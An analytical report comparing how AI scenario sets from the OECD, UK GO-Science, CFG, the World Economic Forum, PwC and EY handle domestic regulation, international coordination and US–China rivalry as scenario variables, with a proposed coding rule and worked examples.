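# How published AI scenarios treat regulation, international coordination and great-power rivalry

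## Regulation, coordination and rivalry as variables in a scenario set

A scenario set is a group of contrasting futures, published together, that planners use to explore an uncertainty without relying on one forecast. Oil companies and governments have used them for decades. Since 2023, a growing number of scenario sets have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI). Their publishers include the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the World Economic Forum, consultancies, think tanks and the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence.

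Anyone who writes a set of AI scenarios has to decide how to treat three political questions: whether governments impose binding rules on the companies that build AI, whether they agree on common rules with one another, and how hard the United States and China race. An author can vary the three answers separately, combine them into a single scale from cooperation to hostility, hold one constant, or leave one out. Authors often make this choice without comment, and it determines which futures the set includes.

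### Three questions that sound like one

Regulation means how strongly states bind AI developers and users within their own borders. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, as a law that sorts AI systems by risk and regulates them accordingly. The EU has since passed the Act, and it needed no treaty with the United States or China to do so. It makes more sense to treat the EU as one jurisdiction than to treat the Act as an international agreement, because the Act works like domestic law inside a single market, even though twenty-seven states had to agree on it.

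Coordination means how far states agree on common rules, standards or limits for AI and keep to them. An agreement that nobody honours is weak coordination. In November 2023, the UK hosted a summit on AI safety at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on managing AI risks through joint effort. The declaration slightly increased coordination but didn't change regulation, because it put no legal duty on any developer.

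Rivalry means how intensely great powers compete for advantage in AI, including military advantage. GO-Science notes that in the same year as the summit, the United States announced limits on American investment in China's AI, quantum computing and advanced chip industries, citing national security. The two rivals therefore signed the same declaration while continuing to compete. The declaration required little of either country, but there is a stronger precedent from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers but kept competing in warheads.

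The investment limits also show how close the definitions are to one another. As domestic law, they could be mistaken for regulation. They are a sign of rivalry because they restrict investors in order to secure an advantage over another power, and they place no duty on those who build or use AI.

### How a set is made

*The Current state of scenario development* (2007) traces the usual technique, a matrix method, to Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack devised it in the 1970s, and to the consultancy Global Business Network. Consultants and their clients then made it the default for nearly all scenario work.

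In *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK government's manual for this kind of exercise, a group first lists the forces that might change its policy area and places each on a grid by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. The forces that are both important and highly uncertain are called critical uncertainties, and the manual specifies at least ten. The group turns each one into an axis between two opposite outcomes, called poles. It then sorts the axes into two clusters, takes one axis from each (or makes a broader axis out of the whole cluster), crosses the two, and writes a story for each quadrant. In *Scenarios* (2024), the worksheet for workshop facilitators, participants vote for their preferred axes and have 45 to 60 minutes to get from the list of uncertainties to the finished matrix.

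Larger projects use morphological analysis: they assign a few possible values to each of several variables, list every combination and discard those that make no sense. For the 2024 edition, GO-Science grouped 27 sub-uncertainties into five critical uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and ruled out implausible pairings, leaving 13 candidates. An expert vote helped pick the final five.

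The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did something similar for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. It started with 25 parameters, kept nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten archetypes, which became the basis for its narratives.

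### Where variables merge

Scenario teams mostly merge variables at the clustering step, before writing any narrative. To shorten a long list, they group related items under one heading and give that heading two poles. The items under it can then no longer vary independently.

The sample productivity axis in *The Futures Toolkit* runs from high and steady growth to low and fluctuating growth, which leaves no place for high but fluctuating growth. The manual's example from a Net Zero project has the same problem on a larger scale. GO-Science combined three smaller axes, about shared ownership, business attitudes to emissions targets, and trust in government, into a single axis called social cohesion and institutional trust. That axis has no place for a country whose citizens trust the government while its businesses oppose the targets. An AI example in *Creative approach 2x2 scenarios*, a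 guide from the United Nations Development Programme, uses an axis from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". This leaves out rapid but uneven adoption, which seems at least as likely as either.

The sample matrix in the worksheet *Scenarios*, which concerns a pandemic, comes closest to governance. One axis runs from cross-border collaboration to insularity and nationalism, so the matrix has no place for a nationalist government that shares vaccine data. The other runs from a short pandemic with fast vaccines and no recurrence to a long one with slow vaccines and recurrence. Covid-19 fits neither end, because it brought fast vaccines and years of recurrence.

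A matrix has two axes, and the manual's suggested pair is technological change and social change. If that advice is applied to AI, the pace of technical progress will probably take the first axis. Regulation, coordination and rivalry must then share the second with all other social factors or be left out. Under the manual's method, the two clusters of factors should be independent of each other, but there is no similar test for whether the factors within a cluster belong together.

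A scenario set with more axes has less need to combine regulation, coordination and rivalry, but it may still do so. GO-Science had five axes and still grouped international cooperation on AI with the general level of conflict in the world. CFG's nine parameters include one for an escalating strategic rivalry between the United States and China and another for a multilateral AI safety agreement. The rivalry parameter is "yes" if both governments have launched big projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion, to outpace the other. The agreement parameter is "yes" if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding framework that restricts AI models above some threshold. Either parameter can be "yes" without the other. None of the nine concerns domestic regulation.

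Authors can also split a cluster into separate variables again. After reviewers commented, the 2026 edition of GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* separated worker displacement from AI adoption, because a shared heading conflated how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs. The same reasoning would apply to separating regulation, coordination and rivalry.

### The coding rule

A variable can turn up in a scenario set in five ways.

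- It can have an axis of its own, or its own score or branch, as rivalry does among CFG's parameters.
- It can be part of an axis that also carries something else, as trust in government is in the Net Zero example.
- It can be a detail of the narrative. CFG has no parameter for domestic regulation, yet in its "Big AI" scenarios regulatory uncertainty slows the growth of models around 2027.
- The authors can hold it fixed, at one value across all the scenarios, by choice or by assumption. GO-Science writes its scenarios "policy off", without new intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against them. That fixes British regulation and leaves other countries free to change theirs.
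- It can be absent.

Two variables are merged if no score, axis or branch lets them differ, and separated if each can take its own value within one future. The publishers do not classify their scenario sets this way, so these labels are an outside interpretation of their documents, which the publishers might well dispute.

A scenario set can treat regulation, coordination and rivalry as separate variables but publish only some of their possible combinations. CFG, for instance, removed every combination in which the US–China rivalry escalates before AI systems can automate AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the gains from such automation. It also acknowledges that some of the finer variations were lost when it grouped the remaining combinations.

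### Eight combinations

Suppose each of the three variables has only two values. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations.

| | Regulation | Coordination | Rivalry | What the future looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | Strong | Mild | States share limits on AI, enforce them at home and feel little pressure to race |
| B | Strong | Strong | Intense | Rivals keep common limits, enforce them at home and compete hard within them |
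| C | Strong | Weak | Mild | Each state binds its own developers in its own way, with few common rules and little racing |
| D | Strong | Weak | Intense | Great powers race while keeping their own developers under tight legal control |
| E | Weak | Strong | Mild | States agree on and keep common standards but put few legal duties on developers at home |
| F | Weak | Strong | Intense | Rivals keep an agreement on some uses of AI, leave developers largely free and compete everywhere else |
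| G | Weak | Weak | Mild | Companies set the pace, and governments neither bind them, nor agree, nor race |
| H | Weak | Weak | Intense | Great powers race, with few rules at home or abroad |

E is among the less plausible of these, because states usually keep a common standard by writing it into domestic law. It can still happen where the agreement covers governments' own use of AI, or where companies follow a shared technical standard without being legally required to.

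Merging all three variables into one axis leaves two futures, one at each end. The obvious pair is A and H, the orderly world and the free-for-all. But someone who expects competing governments to strictly regulate their own laboratories would tie strong regulation to intense rivalry and weak coordination, and get D and E. The eight rows form four pairs of opposites (A and H, B and G, C and F, D and E), and a single axis keeps one pair and drops the other six rows.

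A scenario set that fixes one variable and varies the other two independently can include four combinations. If regulation is fixed at weak, these are E, F, G and H. If rivalry is fixed at intense, they are B, D, F and H.

Merging two variables also leaves four scenarios. If strong coordination always comes with mild rivalry, and weak coordination with intense rivalry, while regulation varies, then A, D, E and H remain. Fixing a variable removes every scenario in which that variable takes its other value. Merging coordination and rivalry instead removes B and F, where rivals keep an agreement but still compete, and C and G, where states neither agree nor race. Fixing one variable and merging the other two leaves only two scenarios.

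These numbers are upper limits. A set of five scenarios can fill at most five rows if each scenario fits in one row, however many axes the set uses.

### Where the rule is weak

Giving each variable only two values makes a crude grid. GO-Science scores its scenarios from 1 to 5, and on that scale three separate variables would have 125 combinations, while one merged axis would have five. A finer scale does not restore the distinctions lost in merging the variables. It arguably makes the merged axis harder to read, because a 3 could mean that regulation, coordination and rivalry are all moderate, or that strict domestic law and intense rivalry have offset each other. A future at the midpoint is better left out of the table than assigned to a row that doesn't fit it.

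GO-Science calls its two-pole axes an "unrealistically binary simplification", which it needed to cut down the number of scenarios before restoring detail in the prose. Teams differ in how much detail they restore. *Practicing the scenario axes technique* (2006), based on two years of observing professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, found them using axes in three ways side by side: as a backbone, as a building scaffold and as a foundation. Published methods are no more uniform. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (2014), Ramirez and Wilkinson report that interpretations of the matrix vary significantly even among practitioners of the same school.

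CFG initially assumed that the state-backed race in its arms-race scenario would end in acute conflict. Outside experts suggested a long standoff as an alternative, and CFG wrote both endings. Because a scenario can move away from its first design like this, coding a set requires reading the stories as well as the axes. Even in a well-written set, though, a detail counts as a variable only if a branch depends on it. Otherwise, a mention of strict national laws in a world with little international agreement remains a narrative detail, because a policy team cannot vary it while holding the rest of the set steady.

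The last weakness is that coding depends on judgement. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a paper on what governments must be able to do in an AI emergency, includes a first attempt to match a library of AI scenarios to the five worlds of GO-Science's 2026 edition. Every scenario fitted at least two worlds. Coding governance variables is a different task, but it requires similar judgements, and two careful readers could differ on either. They are least likely to differ over a set like CFG's, which has a written threshold for what counts as an agreement. If a set consists only of stories, coders have to set that threshold themselves.

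## OECD scenarios built on the pace of AI progress

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, presents four scenarios with written thresholds for AI capabilities but none for government responses. It aims to give governments a baseline range of plausible views on how capable AI could be by 2030. The paper uses information available up to October 2025 and assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. It doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its 38 member countries.

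### What separates the four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature, extrapolated past trends and interviewed nine technical experts chosen for their knowledge of computer science or robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All eight interview questions were about what AI will be able to do, when, and with how much human help. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the proposed scenarios.

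The scenarios describe capability using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which are still in beta. The indicators are nine scales for abilities such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, with 5 roughly at human level. In late 2024, the most advanced systems scored 2 or 3 on every scale.

The paper's second measure is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. For software engineering, the paper starts from a little over two hours, assumes the length doubles every seven months, and then varies the doubling rate.

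| Scenario | Assumed growth in task length | Software task finished half the time in mid-2030 | Scores on the nine indicators | What policy might have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops at double the 2025 length | 4 hours | 2 to 3 | Stalled development |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 2 to 4 | Slowed development |
| Progress Continues | Doubling stays at the current rate | 24 days | 3 to 4 | Supported continued development |
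| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | 4 to 5 | Sped up development |

In Progress Stalls, the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and still need detailed prompting and review. In Progress Slows, AI systems are useful assistants for well-defined tasks. In Progress Continues, they carry out month-long digital projects within the direction and limits that people set. In Progress Accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and can revise their own strategic goals.

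The four scenarios differ only in how fast the most advanced AI systems improve. Each has two variants that change the mix of abilities. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of Progress Continues, systems handle multi-step tasks well but can't durably learn anything beyond their training data. In "Digital-Only AI", robots lag far behind software. The two variants of Progress Accelerates are artificial general intelligence, with a score of 5 on every scale, and superintelligence. None of the eight variants changes a law, a treaty or a relationship between states.

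### Where governance comes in

Governance appears in two places in the paper. The first is a short passage on social, economic and institutional influences on AI progress, where Hobbs and colleagues list regulation and policy next to economic conditions and public opinion. They also discuss geopolitical fragmentation, which is close to rivalry, and expect that it could limit access to computing power, data and skilled people, or trigger large national investments. They add that how much energy and water data centres get depends on policy, and give the example of Chile, where Google stopped building a data centre after concerns about its water use.

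Each scenario also has a paragraph on how the world got there, which includes policy as a possible cause, whether it worked "deliberately or unintentionally". For example, AI progress might stall because deep learning has reached its limits, because a government stopped it, or because a law written for some other purpose had that effect.

Under the coding rule, regulation is therefore a detail of the narrative. Rivalry comes up in the discussion of influences but in none of the scenarios, and coordination between states is absent. None of the three is held fixed, since policy may differ from one scenario to the next, but the scenarios leave policy unspecified.

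Hobbs and colleagues give no explicit reason for not building their scenarios on governance. The closest they come is saying that "both the direction and magnitude of these influences" are uncertain and referring readers to an earlier OECD document, *Futures of Global AI Governance*. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because it is normally a reason to build scenarios on a factor. They are also uncertain whether algorithms will keep improving, and they use that to distinguish their scenarios. They probably left governance to the earlier document and focused on capability in their own.

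### The case for capability alone

A baseline like this lets each user add their own assumptions about governance. A labour ministry can use Progress Continues to examine how employment might change under its country's present laws and under a stricter AI law, and ministries in other countries can do the same with their own laws. Any single assumption about regulation would suit only some of the OECD's members, and an intergovernmental body would probably find it hard to agree on how the United States and China will behave.

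The OECD's advisers favoured exploring AI capabilities before their effects. According to the OECD's summary of the Expert Group's November 2024 meeting, the discussion settled on two kinds of scenario. The first would explore how AI capabilities might evolve, and the second, which could build on the first, would explore effects on areas such as healthcare, education and the media. One expert argued that nobody can predict the impacts or identify the policy issues without first understanding the technology.

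OECD reports that at the group's June 2024 meeting, a member proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few capabilities advance dramatically and everything else stays the same. The member's example was a language model that improves a great deal but still makes things up. Changing only a few things at once would make it easier to trace an effect to its cause. Variants such as "Forgetful AI" closely resemble that proposal, whether or not it inspired them.

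Capability is also easier to check than politics. In 2028, readers should be able to compare the length of task that AI systems can finish with the four projections and see which is closest. CFG's yes-or-no test for rivalry is much cruder. Others can easily reuse a baseline, too. According to the OECD's page for *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, the work contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one of a series of expert reports that grew out of the Bletchley Declaration.

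### When policy changes the pace

Building scenarios on the pace of AI progress works only if governance can be added afterwards, but regulation and rivalry help determine how fast AI improves, so they are already part of the baseline.

On one measure of how well language models predict text, Hobbs and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to more computing power, more data and larger models, and the rest to better algorithms. If the growth in computing power continues, a single training run in 2030 might draw about 6 gigawatts, compared with the 20 or so that all data centres in the United States draw now. Governments can influence that growth through decisions on power stations, grid connections and building permits. They can also restrict the sale of advanced chips to a rival, although the paper never mentions export controls. Rivalry can also speed up progress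 if a government responds by paying for its own data centres.

Some combinations of capability and governance therefore make little sense without further explanation. If a user adds a binding international cap on training compute to Progress Accelerates, the acceleration has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from better algorithms or from AI systems that help with the research. That future is possible, but it differs from the paper's scenario, in which continued growth in computing power is one of the drivers. Adding strict regulation to Progress Slows risks counting the same law twice, because that law may be the reason progress slowed.

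How much this matters depends on how far policy can change the pace, which Hobbs and colleagues don't estimate. They do show that the dates are sensitive to the rate of improvement. They call the 10% speed-up behind Progress Accelerates "relatively arbitrary" and try two others. The scenario arrives in 2027 if each doubling comes 30% faster, and in 2034 if it comes 3% faster. Policy could therefore shift the date by several years without having a very large effect on the rate.

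The OECD paper doesn't answer the objection directly, but its treatment of causes suggests a reply. Each scenario describes a level of capability that several causes could produce, and policy is only one of them. This is enough for many users. An education ministry planning for the Progress Stalls scenario needs to know what AI can do in a classroom in 2030, and may not care why progress stalled.

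The reply is weaker for anyone planning past 2030, because different causes of a stall call for different preparations even when they produce the same indicator scores in 2030. If a law had stalled progress, a new government could repeal it, and AI might then improve quickly. A plateau caused by the limits of deep learning would last until someone found a better method.

The OECD set is least useful to officials who want to test an AI law. It has no policy-off rule like GO-Science's, so the scenario they use may already result partly from their own government's decisions. This hardly matters for policies that have little effect on AI development, such as school curricula or unemployment insurance.

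Hobbs and colleagues allow technology and society to diverge to some extent. They write that rapid technical progress could coincide with slower adoption and declining public acceptance, and that a technical plateau could coincide with high investment. They offer no similar combination for policy, such as rapid progress under strict regulation, although their method doesn't rule it out.

The scenarios track the most advanced AI systems, regardless of who builds them. A world in which American and Chinese developers are level therefore gets the same scores as one in which either country is three years ahead. Governments would probably behave very differently in those two worlds, so a user who wants to add rivalry to the scenarios also has to specify the gap between the countries.

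### The OECD's work on policy and governance

The OECD's other work on the future of AI pays much more attention to governance, though not always through scenarios. Its Expert Group on AI Futures exists to give governments insight into possible futures and equip them to write forward-looking policy, according to the group's concept note (OECD, 2023). The co-chairs are Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official.

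By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members. The OECD reports that it had identified 21 possible benefits of AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options through research, discussion and a survey of its members. In a draft report, the group then picked out the ten most important of each and looked for gaps in what governments already do. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* introduces the finished report, *Assessing potential future AI risks, benefits and policy imperatives*.

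A ranked list presents regulation as a choice for its readers, whereas Hobbs and colleagues treat policy as a possible cause of the world their readers will face. Both approaches are reasonable, but a list can't show how its items combine. For example, it may include a policy that works only if rival powers also adopt it, without indicating whether they will.

The group also used scenarios in its first year, when members described desirable and undesirable futures and explored how the world might reach or avoid them. Schönstein told the November 2024 meeting that the group's scenarios had been a key input to the OECD's Global Strategy Group meeting. The OECD's summary of his remarks doesn't describe those scenarios, so they can't be coded from it.

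The Global Strategy Group's own scenarios are easier to assess because the OECD has described how it built them. The group met on 15 and 16 October 2024, with Canada and Greece as co-chairs, to discuss the futures of global AI governance. According to OECD (2024), the first part of the meeting included non-member countries, business and trade unions, and in the second part members discussed what the scenarios meant for the OECD itself.

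A note on the method in OECD (2024) places the four scenarios in a 2x2 matrix. One axis is how far "the global governance system" gives priority to safety and responsibility, and the other is how far it gives priority to inclusion and access. The system achieves both in the ideal scenario and neither in the worst case. In each of the other two, it pursues one at the expense of the other.

Both axes describe what governance achieves, not how it does so. For example, the scenario with high safety and low access could arise if a group of states agreed on common safety rules and shut everyone else out, which would be strong coordination. It could also arise if rival powers each imposed strict laws at home and kept their technology to themselves, which would be strong regulation with weak coordination. The matrix puts both cases in the same quadrant. Under the coding used here, it merges regulation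 and coordination into a single global system.

Rivalry doesn't have its own axis in the OECD's matrix either. The OECD places "evolving global power dynamics", alongside competitive markets, in a theme that runs through all four scenarios. Rivalry is therefore a topic in each scenario, but the matrix doesn't require it to be stronger in one than in another. This coding applies only to the matrix. The narratives may draw finer distinctions, since the OECD describes its method as "guided by, but not limited to" the two axes.

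Hobbs and colleagues refer readers to *Futures of Global AI Governance*, the background note for this meeting, for regulation and geopolitics. They don't combine it with their own scenarios, but a user could pair each of the four rates of progress with each of the four governance scenarios to get 16 futures. Some would need the same care as a cap on computing power in a world of accelerating AI. This grid would still have no axis for rivalry, so the user would have to decide how intense it is in each future.

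## Governance in consultancy and World Economic Forum scenarios

Consultancies and the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and government leaders, write their scenarios mainly for companies. Companies can't pass AI laws or sign treaties, so these scenarios tend to present governance as part of the business environment, along with trade, public trust and demand.

Three recent sets of scenarios explain their method in enough detail to code. *Value in motion*, by the accounting and consulting network PwC, estimates how AI and climate change could affect the world economy by 2035. The other two are from the World Economic Forum and look ahead to 2030. *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025) covers geopolitics and technology, and its sequel, *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), covers AI and workers' skills.

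| Set | Intended readers | What varies | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Business leaders | The use of AI and the response to climate change | Trust-Based Transformation, Tense Transition, Turbulent Times |
| World Economic Forum, new economy | Business leaders, especially chief strategy officers | Geopolitical context (stable or volatile) and technology adoption (fast and widespread, or slow and concentrated) | Digitalized Order, Cautious Stability, Tech-based Survival, Geotech Spheres |
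| World Economic Forum, jobs | The same | AI advancement (exponential or incremental) and workforce readiness (widespread or limited) | Supercharged Progress, The Age of Displacement, Co-Pilot Economy, Stalled Progress |

EY, another accounting and consulting network, describes four AI futures in *Unlocking Possibilities*: Growth, Transform, Constraint and Collapse. EY attributes them to "careful analysis of emerging signals and trends" and names no axes, so there is no design to code. They are still useful for comparison because EY and PwC disagree about how regulation affects growth.

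### Geopolitical stability as a single axis

The geopolitical axis in the new-economy set runs from a world order that is "stable, predictable and rules-based" to one that is "volatile, conflict-prone and fragmented". It therefore combines coordination (shared rules) and rivalry in a single scale, much as GO-Science does when it groups international cooperation on AI with the general level of conflict.

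The stories are more nuanced than the axis. In Digitalized Order, the United States and China have reached a "grand bargain" that keeps their trade wars from escalating and makes their rivalry more predictable without ending it. This is close to rows B and F of the eight combinations, where rivals keep an agreement and continue to compete. The Forum probably thought real friendship between the two countries by 2030 was implausible. But no scenario has the bargain surviving while the rivalry gets worse, so a company can't use the set to prepare for that.

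Domestic regulation of AI is a detail of the narrative, and Tech-based Survival describes it confusingly. Technology spreads quickly in that scenario, partly because regulation in some places is "lax and lagging". The world has also split into digital hubs with competing regulations, and the Forum advises companies to invest in complying with several blocs' rules at once. Rules can be both weak and different from one another, but the scenario leaves unclear how strict they are, which a company needs to know to set its compliance budget. Most of the regulation in Geotech Spheres is protectionist, which this report defines as a sign of rivalry.

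In the World Economic Forum's scenarios, world output grows by more than 4% a year under Digitalized Order and by about 2 to 3% under Cautious Stability, but stalls or shrinks under Geotech Spheres. The Forum gives eight indicators for each scenario, including an index of geopolitical risk and the average US tariff rate, but none measures AI regulation. For most of the indicators it shows only the direction of change, which it describes as illustrative.

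The two axes match the top two answers in a Forum survey of chief strategy officers. Only 25 people answered. Asked which trends would most affect multinational companies over the next five years, 18 of them (72%) chose the commercialisation of AI and other emerging technologies, and 13 (52%) chose geoeconomic fragmentation. The list of nine trends included government intervention in the economy, such as industrial policy and controls, but had no separate item for AI regulation.

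The Forum has treated regulation as a separate driver before. Shine and Karunska (2025) describe an earlier paper, *Global Economic Futures*, which the Forum produced with the consultancy Accenture. It presents four scenarios for how "geopolitical volatility" and "regulatory stringency" could shape competitiveness by 2030. The paper covers competitiveness in general, not AI, but it suggests that business readers can handle regulation and geopolitics as separate variables. The new-economy paper, published about six months later, builds its matrix from geopolitics and technology adoption and covers regulation within the scenario narratives.

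### Regulation as a consequence

The jobs scenarios have no axis for regulation, coordination or rivalry. Each ends with a paragraph called "Policy and regulatory landscape", after paragraphs on jobs, the economy, value chains and inequality.

In Supercharged Progress, regulation lags behind AI systems that can carry out work on their own. In The Age of Displacement, some governments try to limit mass deployment, but competition makes the limits politically and economically untenable, and efforts to harmonise safety standards reach deadlock. In Co-Pilot Economy, AI standards multiply but vary widely between jurisdictions. In Stalled Progress, many regulators have tightened their rules, but countries have done little to harmonise them.

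Regulation is weak in both scenarios with exponential progress and stronger in both with incremental progress. The World Economic Forum doesn't state this as a rule, and it gives a clear reason why governments fail to restrain AI only in The Age of Displacement. A company therefore can't use the four scenarios to plan for rapidly improving AI under strict laws. It also can't tell from them whether slow progress gave regulators time to act or strict rules helped slow AI down.

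Regulation, international coordination and great-power rivalry are all narrative details in this set. Rivalry gets the least attention. The Forum lists an escalating contest over AI capability among the top risks of Co-Pilot Economy and mentions geopolitical restrictions on computing power in The Age of Displacement. Stalled Progress combines strong national rules with weak international coordination, a common situation for an international company, but in the jobs set that combination comes only with slow AI progress and a poorly trained workforce.

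Deloitte's *Four futures of generative AI in the enterprise* uses the two-axis method, with stakeholder outcomes as one axis. It acknowledges open questions about regulation, cost and the continued advancement of generative AI, but limits its analysis to the long-term results of putting the technology to work. That limit is reasonable for scenarios about using AI inside a company, and because Deloitte states it explicitly, readers know to consider regulation separately.

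### PwC's best and worst futures

PwC turned its scenarios into economic estimates, so readers can trace its treatment of governance from the initial workshops to the final figures. Participants in those workshops discussed regulatory emphasis, the relationship between governments and companies, and the risk and nature of conflict as separate topics.

PwC then used two models in sequence. The first, an AI model, simulates a single company, in which factors such as AI investment, public trust and the number of AI incidents affect one another. The company can be responsible, typical or reckless in its use of AI. PwC mixes these types in different proportions to represent a whole economy and estimate how widely businesses adopt AI and how many human tasks AI creates or removes.

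Those estimates go into a model of the world economy that calculates how prices, production and trade adjust to a change. This second model has one input for baseline growth, two for AI and three for the shift to clean energy.

The best future is Trust-Based Transformation and the worst is Turbulent Times. Five governance conditions change between them.

| Condition | Trust-Based Transformation | Turbulent Times | Place in the models |
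|---|---|---|---|
| International standards | Global standards give companies and countries a basis for trust | Trade tensions hinder international collaboration | No input of its own |
| Relations between powers | Cooperation | Conflict, instability and fractured alignments | No input of its own |
| Government regulation of AI | Slightly stronger or more effective | Slightly weaker or less effective | One of eleven inputs to the AI model |
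| Companies' own conduct | About two-thirds are fully responsible | About two-thirds do no more than the law requires | The mix of companies in the AI model |
| Climate policy | Consistent with 1.5°C of warming | Consistent with 2.5°C of warming | Three inputs to the economic model |

In PwC's *The leader's guide to value in motion*, the world economy grows by 37.2% between 2023 and 2035 in Trust-Based Transformation, by 31.1% in Tense Transition and by 24.9% in Turbulent Times. AI contributes 14.7, 7.7 and 0.8 percentage points respectively. World output was about $105 trillion in 2023, so the difference between the best and worst scenarios is roughly $13 trillion in 2035.

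All three totals include a deduction of 6.8 points for physical damage from climate change, a figure PwC took from a paper that *Nature* has since retracted. Because the deduction is the same in each scenario, any error in it would not affect the gaps between them.

PwC reports the effect of climate policy separately, as the growth each scenario loses by retiring carbon-intensive assets early. This loss is 3.3 points in the best future and 1.7 in the worst. The other four conditions all contribute to the 13.9-point difference in what AI adds to growth, but PwC doesn't estimate the effect of each. If each could independently take its best or worst value, there would be 16 combinations. PwC publishes only the two extremes and a scenario in between.

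A company can't learn from PwC's scenarios what happens if global standards collapse while its own government regulates AI well and most businesses behave responsibly. The outcome might be nearly as good as Trust-Based Transformation or nearly as bad as Turbulent Times. Economists widely use PwC's type of economic model to study tariffs, so it could help with part of this question. But none of the model's six inputs represents a trade barrier or a conflict, and PwC acknowledges that such models struggle with geopolitical shocks.

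The growth estimates are also weak evidence that good governance raises growth. PwC assumes that adopting AI raises productivity by 33% in Trust-Based Transformation, 17% in Tense Transition and 1% in Turbulent Times. It also assumes that for every ten human tasks AI automates, 12, 10 and 8 new ones appear, respectively. PwC drew on published research where it could and chose high, middle or low values from the range to suit each scenario. Most of the gap in growth between the scenarios therefore follows from PwC's judgement that distrust and recklessness would stop AI from raising productivity. That judgement may be right, but it is an input to the economic model, which doesn't test it.

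National and regional interests dominate PwC's Tense Transition scenario, which makes it the natural place to separate regulation from coordination. PwC lets regions differ on climate policy in this scenario, with Western Europe and North America following the 1.5°C path and most other regions following the 2.5°C path. It describes no similar split for AI, though it could have had Europe regulate strictly while other regions did not.

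Under the coding rule, PwC merges all three variables. Its model has a separate index for regulation, which PwC could change on its own, but in the published scenarios the index rises with cooperation and falls with conflict. Trust-Based Transformation fits row A, where all three variables go well, and Turbulent Times fits row H, where none do. Tense Transition is too close to the middle to assign to a row.

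### Whether regulation helps growth

PwC's scenarios group regulation with trust, and trust makes companies willing to rebuild their work around AI, so the scenario with the best economy also has the strongest rules. EY's scenarios reverse this link between rules and the economy. In Growth, EY expects the productivity gains from people working with AI to outweigh efforts to regulate it. In Constraint, trading failures, medical misdiagnoses and other incidents lead the public to demand stricter rules, which may limit how fast companies adopt AI.

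Both accounts are plausible. Hospitals might buy more diagnostic software if a regulator had tested it, and might buy less if approval took three years. A law could have either effect, depending on how well the government designed and enforced it. PwC's index can't show the difference because it combines the "level and efficacy" of regulation in one number, so a strict but badly designed law could get the same score as a light but effective one.

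The choice matters to a company because it determines how the company interprets a new AI law. A reader of PwC's scenarios could take the law as a sign that the economy is moving towards its best future, while a reader of EY's could take it as a sign of the Constraint scenario. Neither set includes both a prosperous and a stagnant future under equally strict rules, so neither helps the company tell which effect is stronger.

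### The case for a general business climate

The argument for this kind of design is that a company can choose where to invest, whom to hire and how carefully to use AI, but has to take regulation and rivalry largely as given. Many of its decisions depend on their combined effect on its costs, customers and access to capital. For example, a retailer deciding whether to automate its warehouses may not care whether weak demand began with a trade war or with a scandal that led to new AI rules.

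A management team can also use only a limited number of scenarios. PwC says its three give companies "a manageable set of scenarios to plan for". Doubling the eight governance combinations to allow for fast and slow AI progress would make 16. At half an hour each, a board would need eight hours to review them before it could discuss what to do.

Scenarios need even less detail if the aim is to find actions that make sense in every future. The World Economic Forum ends both of its papers with nine such "no-regret" strategies. Those in the new-economy paper include strengthening supply chains and building knowledge of geopolitics. A measure that would help in four very different worlds would probably also help in most of the combinations that the scenarios leave out.

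A survey offers some support for giving governance a minor role in scenarios. For *Four AI futures for enterprise tech* (2025), the technology publication The Information asked 261 of its readers about EY's futures. Only 20% counted regulation among the most important drivers of AI in business, and 12% counted geopolitics, including access to chips. Choosing the right uses for AI came first, at 61%.

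The argument is weaker for the largest AI developers, which can influence the laws that bind them, and it doesn't apply to governments. Yet in 2026 EY rewrote its four futures for American federal, state and local officials, as *Will government shape AI's future — or will AI shape government?* EY urges them to set standards and prepare for each future, but the scenario in which regulation tightens is still Constraint, where it follows failures and public anger. Because the scenarios were designed for people who have to adapt to regulation, they give little help to an official who wants to compare strict and light regulation under otherwise similar conditions.

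### Strict rules in one market, export controls in another

Suppose a company makes medical scanners that use AI to detect tumours. One of its main markets requires an independent safety assessment and detailed records before a scanner can be sold. The company's own government forbids it to deliver scanners containing the most advanced chips to another main market.

The first problem is regulation, which the company can solve by paying for the assessment and hiring people to keep the records. The market is then open to it. The second problem comes from rivalry, and compliance work in the foreign market will not solve it. The company has to design a second scanner around a weaker chip, obtain an export licence or give up the sales. The two problems need separate budgets, and either could disappear without the other.

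PwC's scenarios don't fit this company well. Trust-Based Transformation has the stronger regulation, but its global cooperation would probably ease the export controls. Turbulent Times has the conflict, but slightly weaker regulation. Tense Transition comes closest, since technology is fragmented and national interests dominate, but PwC describes no differences in AI rules between regions.

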